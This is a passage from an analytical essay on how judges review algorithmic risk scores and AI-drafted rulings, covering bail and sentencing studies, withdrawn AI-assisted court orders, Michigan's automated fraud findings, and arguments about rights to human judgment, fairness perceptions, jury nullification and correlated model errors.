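Judges performed much worse in a study of a larger city. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in a mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the country to give its judges a risk score. As in New York, the law there allows bail judges to consider only risk.

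Their method separates a judge's skill from her leniency. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and the algorithm would release the 70 it ranks safest. She jails ten people the algorithm would have released and releases ten it would have jailed. If three of the ten she released then misbehave, and only one of the ten she jailed would have, her overrides have added two cases of misconduct. Her leniency can't explain the difference, because the algorithm would have released the same number of people. The researchers used differences in leniency between judges to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved, much as Kleinberg and colleagues did.

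On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it did, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance. The 10% who beat the algorithm also made fairer decisions.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the study covered only 62 judges. The successful tenth is therefore about six people, so any findings about them are tentative. These judges overrode the score about as often as their colleagues did, for defendants who looked much the same on paper. The difference seems to come from information that the algorithm did not have. When the researchers asked the judges what mattered in setting money bail, the better ones put far more weight than the others on mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford, and far less on demographic factors such as race.

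Court records supported the same conclusion. The weaker judges often jailed people with an out-of-state address, although this predicts little about misconduct, and paid too little attention to aggravating circumstances, which predict it better. They also overreacted to individual cases. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they were much more likely to jail low-risk people, which did not measurably reduce misconduct. The better judges more often ordered addiction treatment or counselling instead of money bail.

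To test whether the extra information helped, the researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts on file. The better judges outperformed the model that imitated them, so whatever they added in the courtroom was useful. The weaker judges did worse than their model, as the New York judges had. A better judge would use a fact like the hospital visit in the invented bail case, but the same discretion lets a worse judge jail someone for living across the state line.

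A court would find it hard to pick the good reviewers in advance. They did not differ much from the others in experience, politics or demographic background, and they included both strict and lenient judges. The one notable difference was that fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

Judges improved on a score in Wisconsin, but in the study by Angelova and colleagues they did worse than the score alone. Dane County's harsh cut-off probably explains part of the difference, because it gave the Wisconsin judge an advantage that Angelova and colleagues removed by holding the release rate fixed. Their study is therefore the better test of whether judges can recognise the machine's individual mistakes, and most of the judges in it could not.

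### Virginia's young offenders

The inequality assumes that the judge and the machine have the same goal, but they often don't, especially at sentencing. Virginia's sentencing score for nonviolent offenders is an example. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied how judges used it in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*.

They first tested whether the score affected sentencing by comparing offenders just on either side of the cut-off for a recommendation of diversion, meaning a sentence other than jail or prison. These offenders were nearly identical apart from the recommendation. Those who just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score influenced judges, but they often overrode it, giving diversion to fewer than half of the people recommended for it.

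Judges tended to override the high scores of young defendants and treat them leniently. Age is one of the best predictors of crime, and nearly every risk tool counts youth against the defendant. Courts, however, have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider a 19-year-old less to blame than an older adult. Introducing the score raised young defendants' chance of being locked up by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. The researchers calculate that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had always followed the score.

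Most of those departures would count as errors if only reoffending mattered, but many people would consider them just. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that studies of judges' prediction mistakes, including the New York one, may have overestimated them, because some decisions that look like bad forecasts could be deliberate mercy. New York's bail law leaves less room for mercy than Virginia's sentencing law does, but a judge's dislike of jailing teenagers probably affects bail decisions too.

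The pattern by race is harder to defend. The score had no detectable effect on racial disparities statewide, but the gap between black and white defendants grew in the courts that relied on it most. The gap grew partly because black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more lenient toward white defendants with high scores than toward black defendants with the same scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that race predicted departures from the score even after accounting for age, marital status and employment, and that it was the only one of the four factors associated with longer sentences.

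The score's influence also declined over the years, perhaps because judges did not find it useful. In the version of their study published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable gain in public safety and no reduction in imprisonment. The score was a weak predictor of reoffending. Even a model the researchers built under ideal conditions explained less than 3% of the variation.

### A score as political cover

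Virginia had a second score, for sex offenders. A high score allowed a longer sentence, but a low score did not call for a shorter one. Yet after the state introduced the score, sentences for sex offenders fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that low scores protected judges, who could put some of the blame on the formula if a man they released reoffended. Many of the judges they interviewed said that a judge faces far worse consequences for releasing a man who reoffends than for jailing one who would not have.

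In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail decisions using a natural experiment in which judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40%. Her results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision, as well as the judge's beliefs about the defendant.

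Judges can also use a score as cover for their own decisions. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal courts, reports that judges in pretrial hearings cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. A judge who cites the score only when it agrees with her is not reviewing it in any useful sense, though her rate of agreement with it would still look normal.

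### Can people do what oversight policies ask of them?

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks judges who review a machine's output mostly miss its errors. In his 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he surveyed 41 policies that call for a person to oversee an algorithm. Wilson and colleagues, who build on his work, quote his complaint that such policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

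Green argues that people are bad at checking a machine's output. They defer to the machine when they should override it, and when they do override it, they often choose the wrong cases. He also argues that a safeguard that doesn't work can be worse than none, because an agency can buy a flawed tool and answer critics by pointing to the official who checks each result. If the tool then does harm, the agency can blame the official, who was never in a position to catch the error. Green would require the agency to show that oversight works before relying on it.

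Dyevre and Shahvaroughi do not discuss Green's paper, but their review seems to contradict part of it. They find no evidence in the court data that judges rely too heavily on risk scores. Judges often override the scores, the Wisconsin trial found almost no effect, and in Virginia the score's influence shrank over time. They think this should calm lawyers' fears of automation bias. Laboratory work also suggests that people are stubborn. In one experiment on bail, participants who received the algorithm's advice changed their predictions in only 7% of cases.

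This is a good answer to anyone who expected judges to rubber-stamp risk scores, but a weak one to Green, whose first step covers bad overrides as well as blind deference. A judge who ignores the machine is making her own decisions, with her own errors, rather than catching the machine's. Angelova and colleagues, who published after Green, found that nearly 70% of judges override no better than chance, which strongly supports his first step. But they also found that 10% of judges can catch the machine's errors, so the step does not hold for everyone.

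His second step is harder to assess because it is a claim about why agencies buy tools and whom they blame afterwards, which none of these court studies tested. But in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, Banks (2026) reaches a related view about European courts. She examined what would happen if the judges who use high-risk systems also had to oversee them under the EU's AI Act, and concluded that the task is too big for those judges alone.

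### From scores to finished drafts

All the court studies so far concern a score or a one-line recommendation. A judge who receives one still has to make a decision and put it into words. A language model can draft the whole ruling, including the facts, precedents and reasons, leaving her only to sign it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi deliberately excluded drafting software from their review, so their reassuring conclusion about over-reliance does not cover it.

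Judges may defer more to a draft than to a score. In Wisconsin, the judge would have reached the recommended result about 70% of the time without help, so the judge usually had an independent opinion to compare with the score. A judge who reads a well-written draft first may never form one. The draft is also an anchor, and a more persuasive one than a roll of loaded dice. Rejecting a draft also means writing another, which is a lot to ask of a judge with forty files, while rejecting a score takes no extra work.

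Some errors in a draft are much easier to catch than errors in a risk score. Nobody can look at a score of 4 and see that it should have been 2, because a single case cannot show whether a risk estimate is right. But it takes only a minute to find out from a legal database that a precedent does not exist. In the inequality, c could be close to 100% for invented cases if somebody checks, but close to zero for omissions, like the one in the memo on environmental rules, however carefully the judge reads.

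Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred experiments conducted outside the courts. According to a summary by Wilson and colleagues, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone. These teams did worse on decisions but better on tasks that involved creating something. Writing a ruling involves both, so the same software might improve a court's prose but worsen its decisions.

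Vaccaro and colleagues also found that adding a person reduced performance when the AI was the better of the two, and that the combination did better when the person was. We would expect this from the table of three machines. Wilson and colleagues infer that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. This goes a little too far, because a pair that does worse than the machine would alone may still do better than the person did without it.

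### Two withdrawn orders

In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained errors made by AI. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a shareholders' lawsuit against a drug company. His opinion included made-up quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order named parties who had nothing to do with the lawsuit and misquoted the law it blocked.

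Both judges explained themselves in letters that Senator Charles Grassley made public that October. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and against the rules of his chambers. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with drafting. Each judge said his chambers had released the draft before finishing its usual review, and described steps to prevent this from happening again.

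By the judges' own account, the errors got through because the review that would have caught them didn't take place, not because a fluent draft deceived a careful reviewer. Each ruling went out under the name of a judge whose approval was supposed to be the safeguard, and an outsider could not have known that he hadn't checked it. Neals's ban on AI did not help, because he didn't know that the intern had broken it.

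Lawyers for the losing side spotted the problems in both cases. They had a strong motive to read closely, and the errors were obvious. A draft that cited real cases but left out the best argument against its conclusion would have been much harder to challenge. We can learn very little from two withdrawn orders about how often judges miss a model's errors, because errors that nobody notices leave no record. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to give judges a mix of sound drafts and drafts with known mistakes, then count both the mistakes the judges caught and the sound passages they made worse.

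### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to look for benefit fraud. When a claimant's records didn't match an employer's, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud without any official reading the file. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took it from wages and tax refunds.

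The state stopped the fully automatic findings in 2015 and later reviewed nearly 63,000 cases. The computer alone had decided about 40,000 of them, and 85% of those findings of fraud were wrong. (An earlier review of part of this group had found that 93% were wrong.) A person had played some part in the other 22,600 or so, and 44% of those findings were wrong.

Human reviewers seem to have cut the error rate by about half, and they may have caught more than half of the computer's errors. Suppose the cases they reviewed started out like the cases they didn't, with 85 of every 100 accused people innocent of fraud. A reviewer who confirmed all 15 guilty people and wrongly confirmed 12 innocent ones would leave 27 findings, of which 44% were wrong. Yet she would have cleared 73 of the 85 innocent people, or 86%. The people she cleared would not appear in the state's figures, which cover only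 fraud findings.

But the groups of cases may have differed from the start. If the agency sent its staff the cases with better evidence, the computer's error rate on those cases may already have been 44% before anyone looked at them, and the staff may have caught no errors. We also can't tell from "some part" how much of a file anyone read. Unlike Dane County, Michigan never assigned cases to people at random, so its figures are equally consistent with very good reviewers and useless ones. Either way, people had been involved in nearly 10,000 of the false accusations.

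## Is anyone owed a human decision when a machine is more accurate?

If the only purpose of human review is to catch errors, a good enough machine will make it pointless. Suppose a bail court's program made fewer mistakes on its own than the judges did, even when they reviewed its output. A defendant who insisted on a judge would lower his own chance of a correct decision. Some legal scholars think the court should still let a judge decide his case, for reasons that don't depend on accuracy.

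### A right to a better decision

In his 2020 article "A Right to a Human Decision", Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examined the possible grounds for such a right and found that none of them supports it. The law professor Cary Coglianese explains Huq's reasoning and largely agrees with it in "A Right to a Better Decision", a 2024 essay in *The Regulatory Review*.

For each complaint about machines, Huq asks whether human officials do any better. Machines can be opaque, but so are people, and officials often give no reasons for their decisions. A police officer who stops someone in the street usually offers no written justification, and the US Supreme Court usually offers none when it declines to hear an appeal. Machines can be biased, but programmers can in principle correct a program's bias mathematically, while human bias is hard to remove.

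Huq also doubts that a human decision is more dignified. In a crowded criminal or welfare court, a judge may size up a stranger in minutes, air his failings in public, and rule against him out of dislike. An impersonal machine might spare him some of that. Huq suspects that our wish for human contact is partly habit, and that what seems dehumanising now may seem ordinary to our children.

Huq concludes that if a tool is flawed, the people it affects are owed a better tool rather than a human reviewer. He proposes a right to a decision by a well-calibrated machine that also respects due process, privacy and equality. This right requires much more than accurate risk estimates, and it leaves hard choices open. The COMPAS dispute, for example, was between two reasonable ideas of equality that no tool could satisfy together. Huq also accepts that machines may not match people on decisions that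 involve fundamental value choices.

Coglianese recasts the proposal as a right to a better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it, and expects that people may one day demand machine decisions. He points out that eBay settles disputes between buyers and sellers automatically, and that customers who have used this service are more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute. This is weak evidence, because people who trade often have more disputes and would be more likely to return anyway.

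Huq's comparison is a good answer to anyone who assumes human decisions are humane. But a hurried, humiliating hearing is as much a reason to improve hearings as to abolish them. Machines don't reliably spare people indignity either. The Michigan claimants whom a computer found guilty of fraud never had to face a stranger's judgment, but it's hard to see how that protected their dignity.

### Judges who could stand in the dock

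In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) accept that machines may eventually outperform people and look for a defence of human judgment that would still hold if they did. They propose role-reversibility, the principle that those who judge others should be liable to be judged in the same way.

Part of their case is that a judge who could one day be a defendant has reason to take seriously what a conviction does to a person. Chakravarti (2026), in *AI is showing up in court cases*, similarly writes that jurors imagine what it would feel like to be the defendant.

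The other part is about democracy. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think that citizens should judge one another under rules they have imposed on themselves, instead of receiving verdicts as if from an oracle. A convicted defendant and a juror can then each recognize that they might have been in the other's place. On this view, courts will not be ready for robot judges until robots can also be defendants. They believe that being judged by fellow citizens has value even if it does not make verdicts more accurate.

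An obvious objection is that many judges never face the risks that defendants face. The judge in the invented bail case could be jailed for breaking into a car, but she is very unlikely to break into one. In asylum cases the judge and applicant couldn't trade places even in theory, because nobody can apply for asylum in a country where they are already a citizen. A defender of the principle could reply that only equal liability under the law matters, and that inequality outside court is a separate injustice. That reply works for the bail case but not for asylum cases. The principle fits juries best, since jurors come from the general public.

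Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, calls role-reversibility a formal ideal that serves substantive ends. Democratic government needs this ideal when people do the judging, but AI judges might achieve the same ends without it. For example, if one end is to stop a ruling group from imposing penalties it will never suffer, a program that judged everyone, including the legislators who approved it and the engineers who built it, might achieve this without human judges. This reply is less effective against the claim that citizens should do the judging themselves, because someone who values that for its own sake will not accept a substitute.

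It is hard to say how much accuracy a court should give up for role-reversibility. In a court with 10,000 cases a year, an error rate one percentage point higher means 100 more wrong decisions. A judge who imagined herself as the defendant, not knowing whether she would be one of the 100, might well ask for the machine. Role-reversibility therefore seems a better reason to keep juries for serious crimes, where the public meaning of a verdict matters a great deal, than to require a judge for every bail decision.

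The argument also does little to defend a judge who only signs what a machine recommends. In a review of the paper for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, the law professor Frank Pasquale argued that people must not become functionaries who gather data for more authoritative machines. The judge with forty files could in theory be a defendant herself, but this was supposed to matter because of the judgment she exercises, and she exercises none if she just approves every recommendation.

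### Can judges explain themselves?

A more common argument for human judges is that they can explain their decisions, whereas a deep-learning system may produce a result that nobody can trace. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, considers this one of the strongest arguments for human decisions but tries to show that it fails. Hercules is an ideal judge imagined by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin.

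According to Cox, a losing party wants an explanation to show what justifies the ruling and whether those justifications actually led to it. She calls an explanation "aligned" if they did. Sceptics usually say that human judges' explanations are not aligned because judges hide their biases or don't know their real reasons. Simon (2026), in *Can We Trust Humans with Legal Reasoning?*, similarly argues that the main style of American judicial reasoning violates norms of principled reasoning, as a by-product of the mental processes that make complex decisions possible. Cox's argument is more surprising because it also applies to honest judges who know exactly why they ruled as they did.

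Such a judge may know all the facts and still be unsure what she ought to do, which Cox calls normative uncertainty. Take the tenant who paid her rent a day late because her bank's computers had failed. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 60% chance that she ought to enforce the lease as written and a 40% chance that she ought to do what is fair. She also thinks that wrongly evicting the tenant would be five times as bad as wrongly refusing the landlord. If we count the smaller wrong as 1, the expected harms are:

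evict: 0.4 × 5 = 2

let her stay: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

A judge might let a tenant stay even though she thinks the landlord is 60% likely to be in the right. Her written opinion will probably argue that fairness should prevail and leave out that estimate. This may be a good justification, but it isn't how she reached her decision. If courts reject machines because their explanations don't match how they reach decisions, they are holding machines to a standard that a conscientious judge doesn't meet either.

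This weakens the argument from explanation but doesn't refute it. The landlord can still check whether the opinion states the law correctly and answers his points, whatever the judge was actually thinking. But he can check a machine's written opinion in the same way, so being able to check the reasons isn't grounds for preferring a human judge.

Cox then uses the same uncertainty to argue against Huq and Coglianese. A right to a better decision assumes that we know what "better" means, or that we can pick a definition and build it into the machine. A program built to enforce leases as written will evict the tenant, no matter how terrible the consequences would be if that rule were wrong. It can also make needless mistakes. If the lease allows two outcomes equally and one is clearly fairer, nothing in the program favors the fairer one, even though it would follow the lease just as well. The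 models that Katz and Zamir tested behaved somewhat like this, largely ignoring justice when told to follow the law.

Cox's main concern is how many cases we should settle at once. A self-driving car has no time to deliberate before a crash, so someone has to choose its rules in advance. But courts may exist partly to confront hard cases one at a time. She does not claim to know, in general, which decisions should be settled in advance and which should be made case by case.

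I think she understates a problem with deciding case by case. Different judges will resolve the same uncertainty differently, so the result will depend on who hears the case. Thousands of bail cases raise the question of how bad needless jail is compared with a missed court date, and a legislature can debate that once and apply its answer to everyone. A new question of law is different, because nobody has yet had a chance to think about the rule a machine would need.

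### An opinion that persuades

We may recognise a better ruling when we read it, even if we can't define one. Volokh's 2019 article *Chief Justice Robots* proposes a test based on this. A program and, say, ten average judges would each write opinions in ten cases, and a panel of experts would rate the opinions without knowing who or what had written them. The program would pass if it did at least as well as the average judge. Volokh chooses that standard because the program would be replacing average judges.

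The panel would rate how persuasive the opinions were. Volokh reasons that a program able to write persuasive briefs can construct the best argument for each possible result, then choose the result with the most persuasive argument. If that argument persuades the experts, they have in effect concluded that the result is correct. He would introduce such programs gradually, starting with drafting opinions for judges to review. If judges consistently adopted a program's drafts, the court could let it decide cases.

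Parts of this now sound plausible, since contract law professors usually preferred the AI's answers in the blind comparison that Ho and Martin describe.

But readers can only be persuaded by what is in front of them. The memo on environmental rules, which used just the top ten results of each search, might have persuaded Volokh's panel, because the experts would need the full case file to notice what was missing. A persuasive account of the facts, such as who started a fight, may also be false. Volokh recognises this and would test fact-finding differently.

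Another weakness of his plan for promotion is that judges' approval of a program's drafts would not show that the drafts are good. Busy judges might adopt them out of automation bias, because the drafts sound confident.

Volokh also says we should evaluate the result and not the process, but defenders of role-reversibility disagree. If they are right that being judged by a fellow citizen is valuable in itself, a program could win every blind comparison and still not be an acceptable judge.

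### Who answers for the decision?

*AI useful to courts, but must never replace human judges*, an opinion piece in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, argues that a judge signs a ruling and answers for it, while nobody can hold an algorithm responsible. Others can criticise a judge's published reasons and, in serious cases, discipline or remove her.

In July 2026 a South African court considered this issue in an appeal between separated parents about their children's schooling. ITWeb's *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* reports that the acting judge's original judgment contained 11 discrepancies, including wrong citations, incorrect quotations and a case that doesn't exist. All three appeal judges upheld his order, though one of them, Ingrid Opperman, referred him to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers. She made no finding that he had used AI, but wrote that if a machine had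 been the true decision-maker, the parties would have been denied their constitutional right to a fair hearing.

Opperman asked for more than a correct result. In *Judges under AI scrutiny*, Nzimande (2026) defends the referral by arguing that other courts and lawyers rely on judgments and are entitled to assume that they contain a judge's own thinking. The case also showed that the commission that disciplines South African judges has no power over acting judges.

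A decision-maker can let someone else write a draft and still be accountable for the decision. The ITWeb article describes how its author, as a trainee in 1999, prepared the first draft of an arbitration award. The losing company complained that the arbitrator had delegated his decision. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal rejected the complaint because the parties had agreed that the trainee would do substantive work and the arbitrator had directed that work.

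A person who signs for a machine may also take blame that belongs to others. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the system's makers and owners.

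The judge with forty files is in this position, because if a man she released on a tool's recommendation commits a murder, reporters will look for her name, not for the official who set the tool's cut-off. Blame can also shift from the person to the machine. Stevenson and Doleac suspected that Virginia's judges used low risk scores as cover for lenient sentences, and Pasquale relays a warning that companies could use robots as "liability shields". When a person and a machine are combined, blame for the errors of either may therefore be shifted to the other.

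It seems fair to blame people for errors they could have found. A judge should therefore answer for citing a made-up case, even if a clerk or a program supplied it. But she has no way to detect a wrong risk score, so responsibility for that belongs with those who built the tool, chose it and were supposed to test it.

Accountability therefore doesn't always require a judge to approve each decision. A named official could be responsible for the tool as a whole, publish its error rate, and lose her job if she hid its failures. The public would then have someone to blame and remove, but the man in the bail case would have no one to tell about his hospital visit. The power to remove judges also isn't always used to correct their mistakes, as the dismissal of New York's most generous immigration judges shows.

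### What people think is fair

Courts also need people to accept their decisions. Earlier research found that people obey the law partly because they believe its procedures are fair, so people might be less willing to obey a court that replaced its judges with machines, even if its rulings improved.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested how fair Americans think machine judges are. In their first experiment, each of 1,710 participants read one story about a 25-year-old man who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drug charge, or a short sentence for manslaughter. He lost in every version. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether he had a hearing, and whether anyone could trace how the decision was reached. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

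Participants rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human on average. Offering a hearing raised ratings by 0.30 points, and making the decision traceable raised them by 0.31. The researchers found no sign that people minded an algorithm more for sentencing than for a camera refund.

The second experiment used only the bail story and had 5,086 participants. This time the gap was 0.58 points. The researchers' estimates imply these average ratings:

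| | Human | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 |
| Decision not traceable | 4.60 | 4.06 |
| Decision traceable | 4.94 | 4.32 |

A hearing and a traceable decision each added about 0.29 points. Together they match the gap, so an algorithm that offers both should seem about as fair as a human who offers neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". It could matter in practice because many human decisions involve no hearing, and hearings before a machine might cost little. But both improvements helped human judges at least as much, so a human who offered them would still seem much fairer than an algorithm that did the same.

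The researchers also tried to find out why people preferred the human. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap, and beliefs about whether the judge had considered all the facts accounted for 27%. Whether the judge understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and whether John felt able to voice his arguments accounted for 2%. These percentages depend on strong statistical assumptions that nobody can verify. If the percentages are roughly right, much of the preference for human judges comes from a belief that they decide better, even though the bail story described both the judge and the algorithm as highly accurate. Good evidence of a machine's accuracy might then shrink the gap.

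All the participants were imagining somebody else's case, in 2020 and 2021, before most people had talked to a capable language model. Someone facing jail might care more about being heard, or more about staying free.

Giving reasons for an automated decision may do more to make it seem fair than making the procedure traceable. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 Germans three administrative decisions, about a refugee's transfer, a daycare place and a university application. Participants read either no explanation, a statement that the decision followed the applicable regulations, the general criteria, how the criteria applied to the particular person, or what would have had to be different for another result. The last two kinds of explanation raised fairness ratings more for automated decisions than for human ones, and in some cases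 effectively closed the gap between their ratings. None of the three decisions came from a court, so the result may not carry over to criminal cases.

Having a person review the machine's recommendation closes the gap too. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) found that people rated decisions by AI judges as less fair, but saw joint decisions by a human and an AI much as they saw purely human ones. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two larger experiments, with 7,651 participants in total, comparing a human, an algorithm, and a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but kept the final say. Combining the two eliminated the gap, except among Black liberals, for whom the gap only narrowed.

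It did so even when the human barely examined the recommendation. The researchers warn that this raises the risk of humanwashing. For example, a court that cared only about seeming fair could have a judge glance at each file and save the cost of a proper review.

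## Can human error itself protect people?

A court that checks its machine properly still relies on people who make mistakes, and some defenders of human judges see those mistakes as part of the protection. The University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* quotes a columnist who thought the result of the war crimes experiment showed either the judges' fallibility or their superior wisdom, and that perhaps the two were "one and the same".

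A juror who ignores a rule may spare someone an unjust punishment, people who err separately can correct one another, and a government may find a thousand judges harder to control than one program. These arguments are better than the literal claim that mistakes themselves protect people, because nobody is safer when a judge misreads a date.

### Mercy that looks like error

In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty. Jurors who did not want a thief to hang sometimes declared that the goods were worth 39 shillings, whatever the evidence showed. These valuations were wrong, but more people would have hanged if a machine had valued the goods correctly.

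Lawyers call it jury nullification when jurors acquit someone they believe broke the law. Jurors can do this because they give no reasons, nobody can punish them for their verdict, and an acquittal is usually final. This freedom mostly favours the defendant, since a judge or an appeal court can throw out a conviction that the evidence doesn't support.

The Ecologist's *That Ceaușescu moment*, which sides with climate protesters, describes a recent English example. In April 2021 a jury acquitted seven activists over a protest against Shell, although the judge had advised that five of them had no defence in law.

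Jury nullification has supporters and opponents in American politics too. In *The Conscience of the Courtroom*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Fox (2026) argues that the framers of the Constitution made the jury a check on abusive prosecutors and that modern courts have quietly taken this power away. In *You Have This Superpower*, Turley (2026) attacks left-wing campaigns that tell potential jurors about nullification, calling them an assault on the integrity of the courts because they encourage jurors to disregard the evidence and the law.

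A machine can be more lenient than a judge. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* describes a trial that law students at the University of North Carolina staged before a jury of three AI systems. All three acquitted a teenager whom a human judge had convicted in the real case, although ChatGPT leaned towards conviction until it discussed the case with the other two. But acquitting someone because the evidence is weak is an ordinary use of the law, whereas nullification concerns defendants whose guilt is clear. Eisha Jain, a law professor on a panel after the trial, described nullification as a democratic check on government power. According to UNC School of Law, she doubts that an AI system would ever ask why a case was criminal in the first place.

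A court could instruct a model to ask that question. The models that Katz and Zamir tested put justice above the legal rules when told to. But if the government wrote the instruction, the defendant would lose his protection against the government.

But the same freedom has also protected murderers. In 1955 an all-white jury in Mississippi took about an hour to acquit two white men of killing Emmett Till, a 14-year-old Black boy. A few months later the men described the killing to a magazine, but because of the acquittal the state could not try them for the murder again. Mystal (2026), in *What Happens When “Your Honor” Is a Robot?*, writes that people's wealth and race bias human justice before anyone weighs the evidence.

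A defender of nullification can blame the way Mississippi chose its jurors. The state drew them from the voting rolls, and officials had kept Black citizens off those rolls. A mixed jury would have been much less likely to agree on an acquittal. This is a good argument for mixed juries, but it also means that the power to ignore the law is only as good as the people who hold it. And because jurors give no reasons, nobody can overturn the prejudiced acquittals while letting the merciful ones stand. The same problem arises with judges who depart from rules in experiments, because whether their sympathy is wise depends on which defendants they find sympathetic.

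Mercy isn't really an error. One juror may acquit a thief because she thinks hanging is too cruel, and another because he slept through the testimony. Both depart from the rule in the same way, but only the first shows mercy, and she may have understood the evidence perfectly.

### Doubt that isn't a probability

Chakravarti, a scholar of juries, makes an argument that depends more directly on jurors knowing they might be wrong. She begins with *Mercy*, a film released in January 2026, in which an AI judge tries a police officer for murdering his wife. The machine gives him a "guilt score" of 97.5%, and he must get it down to 92% within 90 minutes or die. Chakravarti thinks such a score misrepresents what a verdict is. A machine measures how much uncertainty there is, while jurors must also consider what kind it is, and whether it means that they should talk longer or that the prosecution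 hasn't proved its case.

A version of a well-known puzzle in legal philosophy supports her. Suppose 100 people watched a match from one stand, and cameras show that 95 of them climbed the fence without paying, but nobody recorded which 95. Police pick one spectator at random. He is 95% likely to be guilty, yet most of us would be reluctant to convict him, because none of the evidence is about him in particular. Now suppose instead that a witness who is right 95% of the time says she saw him climb the fence, and there is no other evidence. The probability of guilt may be the same, but jurors can question the witness about the light and the distance, and their doubt may grow or disappear as she answers.

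Chakravarti explains why reasonable doubt matters by drawing on the legal scholar James Q. Whitman, who traces the phrase "reasonable doubt" to medieval Christians who feared taking on a judgment that belonged to God. By the 1700s, courts had worded the phrase to acknowledge jurors' hesitation over punishing people. Jurors need not be all-knowing, and they can be confident enough to convict while still uneasy that they might be wrong. American juries must also be unanimous to convict, which raises the bar for evidence and, in Whitman's words, offers "moral comfort" to jurors by spreading responsibility among twelve people.

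Chakravarti's distinction between quantity and quality of doubt is persuasive, but it doesn't clearly separate people from machines. A program could list the missing evidence and report that its 95% comes from a headcount rather than a witness. The program in the film is a bad judge partly because its designers gave it one number and a deadline. A program may, however, lack the dread of hurting an innocent person, which Chakravarti considers an essential part of judging.

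It is less certain whether dread helps the defendant. The history she relates suggests that the rules of doubt began at least partly for the jurors' sake. If unanimity comforts jurors by dividing the responsibility, it may also make convicting easier for each of them.

### Three judges, or one model three times

In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a group decides more accurately than its members. Suppose three judges each get 80% of cases right, and when one errs, the others are no more likely than usual to err on the same case.

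| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All three are right | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 51.2% |
| Exactly two are right | 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 | 38.4% |
| Exactly one is right | 3 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 9.6% |
| None is right | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.8% |

The majority is right if at least two of the three judges are, which happens 51.2% + 38.4% = 89.6% of the time. By voting, the judges make about half as many mistakes as each would alone. If a court instead consults one model three times, and the model makes the same errors each time, accuracy stays at 80% and the repeated answers only add false confidence.

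The benefit depends on two conditions. First, each judge must be right more than half the time. Otherwise, a majority vote can be less accurate than a single judge. Three judges who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35.2% of the time. Second, the judges' errors must be independent, and those of human judges never fully are. In the car accident experiment, many judges seem to have applied the same outdated rule, so a panel of them could have outvoted a colleague who knew the current law. On the Swiss asylum panels, the chair often seems to have decided the result regardless of what the other two judges thought.

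### How often models err alike

A court could try to get independent errors from machines by buying models from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving 15 models 305 questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

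A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The models averaged about 75%, so if their errors had been independent, the vote should have been right about 98% of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a court wouldn't have known which model to rely on.

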